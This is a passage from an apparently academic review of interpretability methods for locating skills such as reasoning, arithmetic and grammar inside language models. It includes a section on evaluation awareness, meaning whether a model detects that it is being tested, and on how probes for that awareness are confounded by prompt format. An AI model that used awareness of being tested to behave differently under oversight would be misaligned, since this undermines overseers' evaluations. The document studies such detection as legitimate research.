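The steering results are stronger evidence. Hong and colleagues pushed activations towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and towards the recall side on recall questions. Performance improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the other two. They used separate validation items to choose how hard to push. However, they compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, and the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues shows why a comparison with steering in random directions is also needed.

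Another experiment partly makes up for this by pushing activations in both directions. Moving them towards the recall side steadily improved accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro, and moving them towards the reasoning side improved it on GSM8K. Random damage would not be expected to produce this pattern across four models, so the direction seems to influence how the models answer. This doesn't settle what the direction represents, since a push towards calculation would also help with word problems and interfere with questions about facts.

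Hong and colleagues also selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction contradicted GPT-4o's score. Steering raised accuracy on them from 0 to 21%. Because accuracy started at 0, it could only rise. The model would have scored 11% by picking at random from the nine other options. The gain is larger than that, but a model's second choice is usually better than a random guess.

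When Hong and colleagues pushed activations towards recall, accuracy fell less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K templates. A slight push even improved GSM8K scores. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems in training and partly answer them from memory. If so, the group labelled as reasoning, which is used to define the direction, includes questions that the models solve partly by recall.

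The later paper *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question and examines whether it stays the same after further training. It also describes DiRL, a method that computes the direction before reinforcement learning and uses it as a fixed reference to guide exploration. If the direction mainly represents calculation, DiRL would guide the model towards calculation instead of reasoning. Researchers could test what the direction represents with logic puzzles that contain no numbers and factual questions whose answer is a date. A direction for reasoning should put the puzzles on the reasoning side and the date questions on the recall side, while a direction for numbers should do the reverse.

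## What remains of the signal when format is varied separately from content?

Ordinary benchmarks rarely include some combinations of skill and content, such as logic puzzles without numbers or factual questions about dates. A crossed design varies two properties independently, so it includes every combination of them.

Suppose the two properties are skill (arithmetic or trivia) and format (multiple choice or plain questions). Let s be 1 for arithmetic and 0 for trivia, and let f be 1 for multiple choice and 0 for plain questions. The average activation in each of the four combinations, or cells, is then:

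h(s, f) = m + s·a + f·b + s·f·c

Here m is the average for trivia in plain questions, a is the change due to the skill, b is the change due to the format, and c is any further change that appears only when both are present. All four are vectors.

Two ordinary benchmarks supply only h(1, 1) and h(0, 0). Their difference is a + b + c, and no regression can divide that sum into its parts. This is why the regression by Sahoo and colleagues removed the reasoning type along with the dataset. The other two cells supply the missing equations:

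- a = h(1, 0) − h(0, 0)
- b = h(0, 1) − h(0, 0)
- c = h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the cells are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3), so a is (1, 0), b is (0, 3) and c is zero. If c were large, arithmetic would have a different effect in each format, and a direction found in one format might not work in the other.

The design depends on rewriting items without changing the skill they require, but a new format can change that skill. For example, adding answer options to a multiplication problem can let a model find the right answer by checking only the last digit.

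### Evaluation awareness in four cells

The fullest example concerns evaluation awareness, which is whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers look for it the same way they look for skills and face the same problem with format, although it is not itself a skill.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

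| Format | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items |
| Conversational | First turns of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT requests in their original form |

ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot, and MuTual is a benchmark for reasoning about dialogues. The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting. It first sorted the requests by type, because many can't sensibly become test questions, and then turned the suitable ones into items such as four-option multiple-choice questions. Its instructions were not to mention evaluation.

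Length was a confound, since the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user requests from each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts on each side. Some rewrites also contained an answer, for example in a filled-in "Answer:" field. Removing these answers raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that a classifier labelled "evaluation" from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

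Devbunova trained one linear probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user requests in their original form, and another on all four cells. The table shows how many prompts each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Intended label | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first turns | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
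| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first classifier's labels matched the format almost perfectly, and the results were nearly the same at other layers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests in an academic style but kept them free-form, the classifier labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so tone doesn't explain the match.

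The 94.5% is harder to interpret than a similar result for arithmetic would be. The intended label depends on where the request came from, which the model can't see after the rewrite. Four lettered options are a reasonable sign of a test, so a model with evaluation awareness would respond to them too. Layout is not part of adding two numbers, so a supposed arithmetic classifier that responded to it this way would be wrong.

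The 0% for MuTual is weaker evidence. Devbunova describes the first turns as an approximation, but they are a poor one because MuTual tests whether a model can follow a dialogue, and the opening turn alone leaves out that task. A person reading only that turn would have little reason to suspect a test, so "ordinary use" is a sensible label.

### Whether the second classifier recognises evaluation

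Devbunova concludes that the second classifier learned the underlying concept, because it made few errors once format no longer predicted the label. But the label still matches the source dataset, since in both formats all of the prompts labelled "ordinary use" and none of those labelled "evaluation" come from ShareGPT. A classifier could succeed by recognising the topics of ShareGPT requests, which remain after the rewriting, or the style of DeepSeek-V3. In the conversational format it could also use length, because the MuTual turns are shorter than the user requests.

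The test set can't rule this out because Devbunova held out a random 20% of the prompts, so the classifier had already seen examples from every source in the test. The classifier also labeled 100% of the MuTual opening lines "evaluation". If those lines contain almost nothing to suggest a test, it has probably learned what MuTual dialogues look like.

A better test would hold out whole sources, for example by training without GSM8K and then testing on it, along with a second held-out chat dataset to represent ordinary use. The paper comes closest to this with AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks not used in training. Neither classifier labelled any of their 920 prompts "evaluation". Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such classifiers as general safety monitors. The result also counts against the claim that the second classifier recognises evaluation in general, although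 a harmful request may look like something a real user would write.

### Changing the text around identical items

Devbunova compared two formats. Noël kept the text of each task identical down to the byte and varied the wrapper, the text placed around the task. Six wrappers described a test, for instance one in which human supervisors watch the session. Another six described ordinary use, such as an app that passes on a user's request. Pairing each test wrapper with each ordinary-use wrapper gave 36 pairs. Each pair yielded one direction per model, the difference between the average activations under its two wrappers.

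Two directions computed from the same pair of wrappers, on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995. A direction computed from a single item also nearly matched its pair's direction, with a cosine of 0.9925. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.3749. A direction can therefore be very stable across items and still depend on the wording that all the items share.

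Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all wrappers, 39.9% to the choice of test wrapper and 31.5% to the choice of ordinary wrapper. These shares fit the measured cosine. If the parts are independent, two pairs that have no wrapper in common should have a cosine of about 0.273. Sharing the test wrapper adds 0.399, and sharing the ordinary wrapper adds 0.315. Each pair has 25 partners of the first kind, 5 of the second and 5 of the third, which gives an average of:

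(25 × 0.273 + 5 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.588) / 35 = 0.375

Two researchers who each write both wrappers from scratch should therefore expect a cosine nearer 0.27 than 0.37. That is still far above the cosine expected between random directions, so the wrappers have something in common. It may be a representation of being tested, or only vocabulary such as "monitored" and "scored".

The choice of wrapper also changed whether larger models scored higher. Earlier studies scored each model by how well its direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones, then compared scores across model sizes. Noël repeated this with four Qwen2.5 models. With the test wrapper held fixed, three different ordinary wrappers gave correlations of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between score and the logarithm of model size. Across all 36 pairs of test and ordinary wrappers, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Four models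 are few for a correlation, but noise in the items doesn't explain the spread. When Noël split the scoring items in half, the 36 slopes from one half agreed well with those from the other (a reliability of 0.87 after correction for the smaller samples).

To find out how many wrappers a fair comparison needs, Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that divides the variance in a score among its sources. The reliability of a ranking of models is:

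Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here k is the number of wrappers and n is the number of blocks of items. σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw reflects how much the differences between models change across wrappers, σ²_mi reflects how much they change across items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.80 is a conventional target.

With one wrapper and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018, and differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding wrappers without limit would raise the reliability to 0.541, but adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the model-by-wrapper variance (σ²_mw) is 13.4 times the model-by-item variance (σ²_mi). In a separate analysis, choices that published descriptions leave out, such as which tokens and layers to include, accounted for 27.5%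 of the variance, more than any other component.

Noël proposes a reporting standard with these parts:

- Use many wrappers, and cross the test wrappers with the ordinary ones.
- Report the score for every wrapper instead of only a summary.
- Report the score of a content-free direction, for example one built after shuffling the labels, along with its spread.
- State every choice made in processing the activations.

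About nine wrappers would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 if models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wrappers would be enough. The content-free control is needed because content-free directions reached 70–116% of the published scores in one reanalysis. The coefficients are uncertain because they come from only four models. Two further model families gave different values, but reliability was at most 0.263 in all of them.

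The same method produces directions for skills, so a "reasoning direction" derived from a single template could have the same weakness. Researchers would have to measure the size of that weakness separately, because a wrapper that explicitly describes a test may affect the results more than one that introduces a sum.

### A direction from matched prompts

Another approach is to remove differences in format before computing the direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. Each pair presents the same task, once as a request from a real user and once as part of an evaluation. The two versions don't differ in answer options or benchmark layout, so the direction can't simply encode those differences.

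The direction was tested on prompts from two datasets that had not contributed to it: MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. This is better than chance but much weaker than the near-perfect separation that classifiers achieve on confounded data.

The direction's AUROC also varied a great deal by layer. In the Olmo models, it fell below 0.5 at several layers, so the direction ranked the prompts the wrong way round. In Nemotron3-49B, it reached about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then stayed near chance. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using the last one, Nemotron's middle layers separated the prompts again, with an AUROC of about 0.3. But the orientation that worked for GSM8K and TruthfulQA gave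 below-chance accuracy on MASK, whereas a signal for evaluation should point the same way on all three.

Matching the training pairs is only a partial solution, because the test sets still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. That is a reasonable account of how the direction arose, but a direction can still correlate with format by accident and score well on a test where format predicts the label.

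Their control with random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so an arbitrary direction at a given layer is not enough to produce the result. The control is less conclusive for the headline figure of 0.7, because that figure is the best of many layers and the control averages are for single layers. A fairer comparison would use the best layer of each random direction, as in Noël's control.

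Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing activations towards the evaluation side made three of the models more likely to mention being tested. The largest rise, in Qwen3-8B, was about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction is somewhat connected with evaluation, though a direction for the word "evaluator" might have a similar effect. Scoring the direction on Devbunova's four cells would show how much it depends on format.

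### The same sum in digits, words and code

Arithmetic suits this kind of test better because a researcher can change how a sum looks without changing the answer. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that a sum in numerals and the same sum in English words have similar representations inside a model. This similarity doesn't establish that the model uses the same units to solve both.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, examined the units directly. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. To find the units that matter in each format, they compared each problem x with a version x′ in which plus and minus had changed places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The score of unit i is:

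score_i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) × gradient_i

The first factor is how much the unit's activation changes with the sign. The second is how strongly that activation affects the model's preference for its answer to x over its answer to x′. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of copying the activation from one run into the other. The 1% of units with the highest average scores form the circuit for that format.

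In this comparison, a unit that responds only to the presence of digits, or of Spanish, scores near zero because its activation is about the same in both versions. However, a unit that tells plus from minus without calculating anything can still score highly.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit (Jaccard) | Share of the circuit in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
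| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

The Jaccard index divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in either. The last column shows the fraction of each circuit's units that are also in the other, which is 2J/(1 + J) for an index J because the circuits are the same size. Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their units. The overlap is well above chance, but about three-quarters or more of the top units differ even though the problems are the same.

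The shared units seem to matter. Models that shared more units between digits and English solved more of the English problems (r = 0.75), although the trend for Italian was not significant. Within each model, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit-circuit units on each problem. The model was more likely to solve problems with higher totals, but the median correlation in English was 0.38, which accounts for only about 14% of the variation. They also copied the digit circuit's activations from one run to the other, without the approximation. The effect of copying correlated with success in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlations were much larger than for random units.

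Accuracy was a possible confound, because the models solved most problems written in digits but few written in words. For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 problems with correct answers and 400 with wrong ones in each format. The circuit from each format then predicted success in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. This is good evidence that the model relies on something common to all the formats. A circuit from only the 400 wrong answers in digits had almost no predictive value, although the smaller sample may also have made that circuit noisier.

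Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, report much stronger transfer. They posed the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code to three Llama models, and identified the neurons important in each format using only problems that the model answered correctly. They then took calculations that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not another, and copied the activations of neurons important in all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction when the failed run used symbols, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

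Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit, and that failures arise when its neurons have the wrong activations. Another explanation is that the copied activations already contain the answer. The neurons come from layer 16 onwards, and a linear probe could read the answer from the final token with over 50% accuracy by layer 19 and 92% at its best. Copying an answer from one run to another would correct the output even if the model had calculated it differently in each format. The success measure was how often the target's correct answer appeared, which doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

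Their classification of the neurons supports this explanation. They labelled each neuron by the pattern it responds to, such as a range of operands or the final digits of the result. When measured on symbols in Llama-3-8B, about 79% of the labels for shared addition neurons concern the result. The answer was also a single number token in all three formats, so neurons that help write that token would count as shared. The labels were only partly stable across the three formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three, although the sets of labels overlapped much more than chance would predict.

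The formats used by Naganna and colleagues all end in the same number token, while de Varda and colleagues replaced the digits with words. This difference could explain why one study found nearly complete transfer and the other a modest overlap. Neither study included a task that uses numbers without calculation, such as copying the larger of two numbers. Running such a task in every format would show which shared units are specific to arithmetic.

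### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

The change from open-ended to multiple-choice questions is especially relevant because so many benchmarks are multiple-choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that function vectors, or task summaries, grouped by concept in open-ended prompts. In multiple-choice prompts, the groups disappeared and vectors for different concepts became similar.

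Opiełka and colleagues then crossed seven concepts, including antonyms, categories and past tenses, with three formats: open-ended English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations, so they could test whether each attention head's output varied with the concept or the format.

They answered this with representational similarity analysis. For each head, they calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these cosines with a table that contains 1 when two prompts share a concept and 0 when they don't, whatever the format. A head that represents "antonym" the same way in every format gets a high score. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

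The heads that form function vectors were instead chosen by how much copying their activations helps the model give the right answer. In all four models, the two methods' top five heads had none in common, and their top 20 had at most four in common. Copying activations between formats didn't change this result. The heads with the strongest effect on the answer were therefore sensitive to format, while those that represented the concept consistently across formats had less effect.

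Function vectors and concept vectors had different effects when added to a model's activations. In one example, the target was the antonym of "salty". A function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. The function vector for the same concept from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the options began with one. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English prompts and by 35 when they came from multiple choice. Concept vectors transferred better between formats, but usually had a smaller effect than function vectors when the formats matched.

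This result complicates the search for a skill's location. The units with the largest effect on benchmark answers may combine the concept with the answer format, while a more general representation exists elsewhere in the model.

### Adding typical words to ordinary text

A supposed skill signal may also depend on a few words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers often call a feature a "reasoning feature" if it is more active on written-out reasoning than on other text, but such reasoning also contains more words such as "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these features depend on such words by adding the words to text that contains no reasoning.

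Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect features that detect words. Training penalises the total size of the features' activations. In a simple case where the features are perpendicular and have length 1, the network minimises:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

Here h is the activation vector, W contains the features, z contains their activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose a word such as "wait" contributes 1 along a single feature, and the reasoning itself also has length 1 but is divided equally among 100 features, with 0.1 along each. If λ is 0.4, the word keeps an activation of 0.8, while all 100 parts of the reasoning are set to zero. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues offer the calculation only as motivation.

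They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each configuration of model, layer and dataset. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text, for example three single tokens or one three-token phrase. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the change in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and counted 0.8 or more as large. Across 22 configurations, 45–90% of the features became active after the insertion.

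For each remaining feature, a language model wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrased reasoning text in ways meant to leave it inactive. No feature passed all the tests.

These tests are strict, which affects what we can conclude from them. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several kinds of insertion, giving it several chances to fail. They also took the highest activation anywhere in the text, so a feature could fail by responding to the inserted word alone. The paraphrases came from a search for counterexamples, so they show that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. A skill could also depend on many features together even if no single feature tracks it. The results are strong evidence against labeling individual features as reasoning features because their activation differs between two collections of text, but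 much weaker evidence about whether the model represents reasoning.

### What transfer, partial transfer and failure allow one to say

If a signal transfers to a new format, it doesn't depend on whatever changed between the formats. Claims based on that transfer should name the changes, because anything that stayed the same could still explain the signal. Devbunova's second classifier worked in both formats, but the source still predicted the label. The neurons found by Naganna and colleagues may transfer because the answer token stayed the same. To support a claim about a skill, researchers also need to test the signal on new sources and on a comparison task that shares the format but not the skill.

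When a direction or set of units transfers only partly across formats, researchers can claim that the formats share a common part, and ideally report its size, but they can't justify naming the whole direction or set after the skill. They can try to isolate the common part by averaging over formats. By Noël's figures, the common part makes up 27% of the squared length of a typical direction. Averaging all 36 directions would divide each wrapper-specific share by six and raise the common part to about 70%. The averaged direction would then need to be tested on wrappers not used to build it.

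A failure to transfer shows that the classifier, direction or set of units depended on format. The model may still have a format-independent representation elsewhere, as the concept vectors illustrate. Researchers also need to check whether the model can still do the task in the new format. Median accuracy on sums written in Italian words was 6.8%, so a missing arithmetic signal there could mean that the model isn't doing the arithmetic.

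## Do closely matched pairs of stimuli isolate a skill better than whole benchmarks?

A functional localizer needs only two conditions, whereas a crossed design needs every combination of skill and format. One condition requires the skill, and the other is as similar as possible but doesn't require it. Researchers select the units that respond more to the first. When both conditions have the same layout and length, neither property can explain the difference in response, so a localizer is usually more informative than a comparison of two benchmarks. But the conditions always differ in something besides the skill, and in several published localizers that additional difference is large.

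### From brain scans to language models

The method comes from brain imaging. The region that responds to faces, for example, lies in a slightly different place in each person, so a researcher who measures the same coordinates in everyone will partly miss it. A localizer is a short extra task that solves this problem. Each volunteer looks at faces and at other objects, and the researcher marks the places in that person's brain that respond more to faces, then measures only those places in the main experiment. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher defended this approach in *Divide and Conquer* (2006). Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues applied it to language in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language* (2010), comparing sentences with lists of non-words such as "blay".

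In language models the problem is more extreme, because the units of two models don't correspond at all. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the brain-imaging procedure to find comparable units in different models:

1. Run the model on every item in both conditions and record each unit's activation.
2. Calculate a t statistic for each unit, which measures how reliably its activation differs between the conditions.
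3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t. Some later work keeps only units whose t is statistically significant.
4. Check that the selected units respond the same way to new items.

The units are the coordinates of each layer's output. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310.

The statistic is Welch's t, which allows the two conditions to have different variances:

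t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the unit's average activation magnitudes in the two conditions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. Suppose a unit averages 1.30 on 240 sentences and 1.00 on 240 lists of non-words, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6. Then:

t = 0.30 / √(0.64/240 + 0.36/240) = 0.30 / 0.0645 = 4.65

A second unit might differ by only 0.10 between the conditions but have standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.12. Its t is 7.75, so it ranks higher than the first unit, although its difference is a third as large. A unit can therefore rank high because its difference is consistent, even if that difference is too small to have much effect on the model.

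The calculation uses magnitudes, so it ignores the sign of an activation. A linear probe could easily find a unit that separates the conditions perfectly by staying close to +1 on every sentence and −1 on every list of non-words. But that unit's t would be near 0, because its magnitude is the same in both conditions.

The result also depends on the rule for selecting units. Keeping the top 1% always selects some units, even if none really distinguishes the conditions. A significance test can select none, but it needs a correction for the number of units tested, because about 6,550 of 131,072 units would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level by chance.

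Testing on new items can show whether a unit reached the top of the list by luck, but it can't expose a confound, because new items from the same two conditions contain the same confound. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness were almost identical across items but still depended on the wording those items shared.

### Sentences and lists of non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues took their language stimuli directly from neuroscience: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words. They located the most language-selective units in 18 models with up to 13 billion weights. In ten of these models, they set the top 1% to zero and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing randomly chosen units. The table shows averages over the ten models. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, while GLUE covers language understanding more broadly.

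| Benchmark | Intact model | Without language units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so the models lost about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. They also stopped producing normal text. Given the start of the sentence about the quick brown fox, the ablated Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", while the same model with random units ablated instead completed it correctly.

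The selected units are clearly important, but this doesn't show that they are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a language model receives every task as text, so a model that can't process sentences will fail every task. People who lose language after brain damage can often still do arithmetic, but these ablated models can't process the question.

A further experiment helps to identify what the units respond to. It used four kinds of stimulus that cross real words with sentence structure:

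| | Sentence structure | No sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | Ordinary sentences | Scrambled sentences |
| Non-words | Sentences whose content words are non-words | Scrambled non-words |

In the human language network, ordinary sentences produce the strongest response, followed by scrambled sentences, structured non-words and scrambled non-words. The models' language units, unlike random units, had a similar profile on average. They also responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. They therefore seem to respond to both words and structure, which makes "language units" a reasonable name and "grammar units" too narrow.

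### False beliefs and hard sums

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for other abilities. One targets theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. It compares ten stories in which a character has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. The other targets the multiple demand network, a set of brain regions that respond more to harder tasks of many kinds. It compares 100 hard sums that use numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 easy ones that use numbers between 1 and 20.

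AlKhamissi and colleagues found evidence of units specialised for theory of mind in four of ten models and for demanding tasks in three. On multiple-choice questions from MATH, Phi-3.5-Mini's score fell from 40.3% to 32.1% without its "demand" units and rose slightly without random units. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.1 points without its demand units, but 2.6 points without random units.

Even Phi's result doesn't clearly fit the prediction that accuracy would fall most on harder questions. Its accuracy fell by 14.0 points on the easiest level and 4.6 points on the hardest. But it had scored only 31.9% on the hardest level, where guessing gives 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall there. AlKhamissi and colleagues treat these experiments as a first look, with one benchmark per ability. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) later put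 both localizers through a stricter ablation test.

The theory-of-mind localizer also has too few stories for so many units. With ten stories in each condition, about 1% of units would have a t above 2.55 even if no unit distinguished beliefs from photographs. Selecting the top 1% could therefore yield only units that don't make this distinction. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind units were more scattered across layers than the others and suggested the small number of stories as a possible reason.

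### What the matching leaves uncontrolled

More stories would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't remove the differences between the conditions. False-belief and false-photograph stories are well matched because both require the reader to keep an outdated version of the world separate from the current one. But the belief stories contain more words such as "thinks" and "believes", and more about what people do and why. A unit that responds to mental-state vocabulary would look like a theory-of-mind unit. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens for this localizer, so every such word contributes to the result.

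The sums have a simpler confound. Numbers in the hard sums all have three digits, while those in the easy sums have one or two. Small sums are also much more common in ordinary text. A unit that responds to long or unusual numbers would pass the test without doing any calculation. The test also relies on a human standard of difficulty. Both conditions require arithmetic, so comparing them should cancel out arithmetic and leave the extra effort that hard sums take. People have to carry digits and hold partial results in mind, but a transformer applies the same layers to every token, whether the sum is 4 + 2 or 137 + 164.

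Sentences and lists of non-words differ most of all, because only the sentences have familiar words, a meaning, a topic, grammar and a fairly predictable continuation. Even length is hard to match. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut each item to 12 tokens, but tokenizers usually split an unfamiliar string into several pieces, so 12 tokens may cover nearly a whole sentence but only a few non-words.

These contrasts worked well in brain imaging partly because a sentence and a list of non-words look similar on a screen, which controlled for what the volunteers saw. A language model's only input is tokens, so the two are very different for it from the first layer onwards.

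### Sentences that differ in one word

Grammar allows much closer matching. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, such as "the actress stands" and "the actress stand". BLiMP contains 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used each of the 67 sets as a localizer in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. Each localizer compared the grammatical sentences with the ungrammatical ones, which had the same topics, templates and lengths and nearly all the same words.

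Kryvosheieva and colleagues first checked whether the selection was stable. They split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and used each half separately to select the top 1% of units. The two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with 1% expected by chance. They then repeated the test using only grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical", and the overlap fell to 1.03%. If the method had merely picked units with unusually large or variable activations, those units would still have appeared in both sets.

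They then compared the sets for different phenomena. Most phenomena shared few units, and no unit belonged to all 67 sets. The main exception was agreement, the rule that words must match in a property such as number or gender:

| Type of agreement | Example of a violation | Overlap between phenomena of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "these boy" | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb | "the actresses stands" | 40.3% |
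| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | "Katherine can't help himself" | 23.1% |

Phenomena from two different types of agreement shared 15–23% of their units on average. Agreement phenomena shared only 6–8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement.

Two of the phenomena test whether a determiner and a noun agree in number, but one creates the error by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner. Their sets of units overlapped by 86%. A unit that responded only to a changed noun would not be expected to appear in both sets.

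### Why overlap is better evidence than separation

When two datasets produce different activity in a model, the cause can be a single difference that the researcher overlooked. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, separated three benchmarks perfectly but could not tell whether reasoning contributed to the separation.

Two contrasts are less likely to select the same units by accident than to select different ones. Suppose one contrast selects units that respond to either a skill or confound A, and another selects units that respond to either the same skill or confound B. Either confound could make the two sets of units differ, but a unit that doesn't respond to the skill can be in both sets only if it responds to both confounds. Keeping only the units selected by differently worded contrasts therefore removes the confounds of each, provided that the confounds are different.

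Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the search in Russian and Chinese, using the Gemma model. Agreement units for English and Russian overlapped by an average of 10%, although the languages have different alphabets and few words in common. The overlap between English and Chinese was only 2.2%. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. Similar words may explain part of this trend, because related languages such as Czech and Serbo-Croatian also share vocabulary.

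A confound that all the contrasts share can still produce overlap. Ungrammatical sentences are less probable than grammatical ones, so units that track unexpected words could appear in many of the sets. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested a related possibility by replacing nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that this contrast selected overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%.

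They conclude that the agreement units respond mainly to grammar, because 13.3% is lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But the lowest of those overlaps is 15.3%, so the margin is small. The agreement units also had more in common with this word-substitution contrast than with grammatical phenomena outside agreement, so part of what the agreement phenomena share could be a response to a word that doesn't fit, in grammar or meaning.

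The ablation results support a modest role for the units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units using half of the pairs for a phenomenon, set them to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. Phenomena with more stable sets of units did not have larger drops, so a unit can respond reliably to a contrast without having much effect on the model's choice. The experiment tested each set only on its own phenomenon, so it doesn't show whether the units common to several types of agreement are the ones that matter.

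### Pairs that change the answer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) extended the use of paired items from grammar to reasoning. They built 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item has a second version with a different correct answer. For example, 86 + 15 is paired with 86 + 16. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than the models Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied.

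Instead of a t statistic, they used attribution patching, which de Varda and colleagues applied to sums in digits and words. Unlike a t statistic, this method gives a low score to a neuron that responds to the change but doesn't influence the answer.

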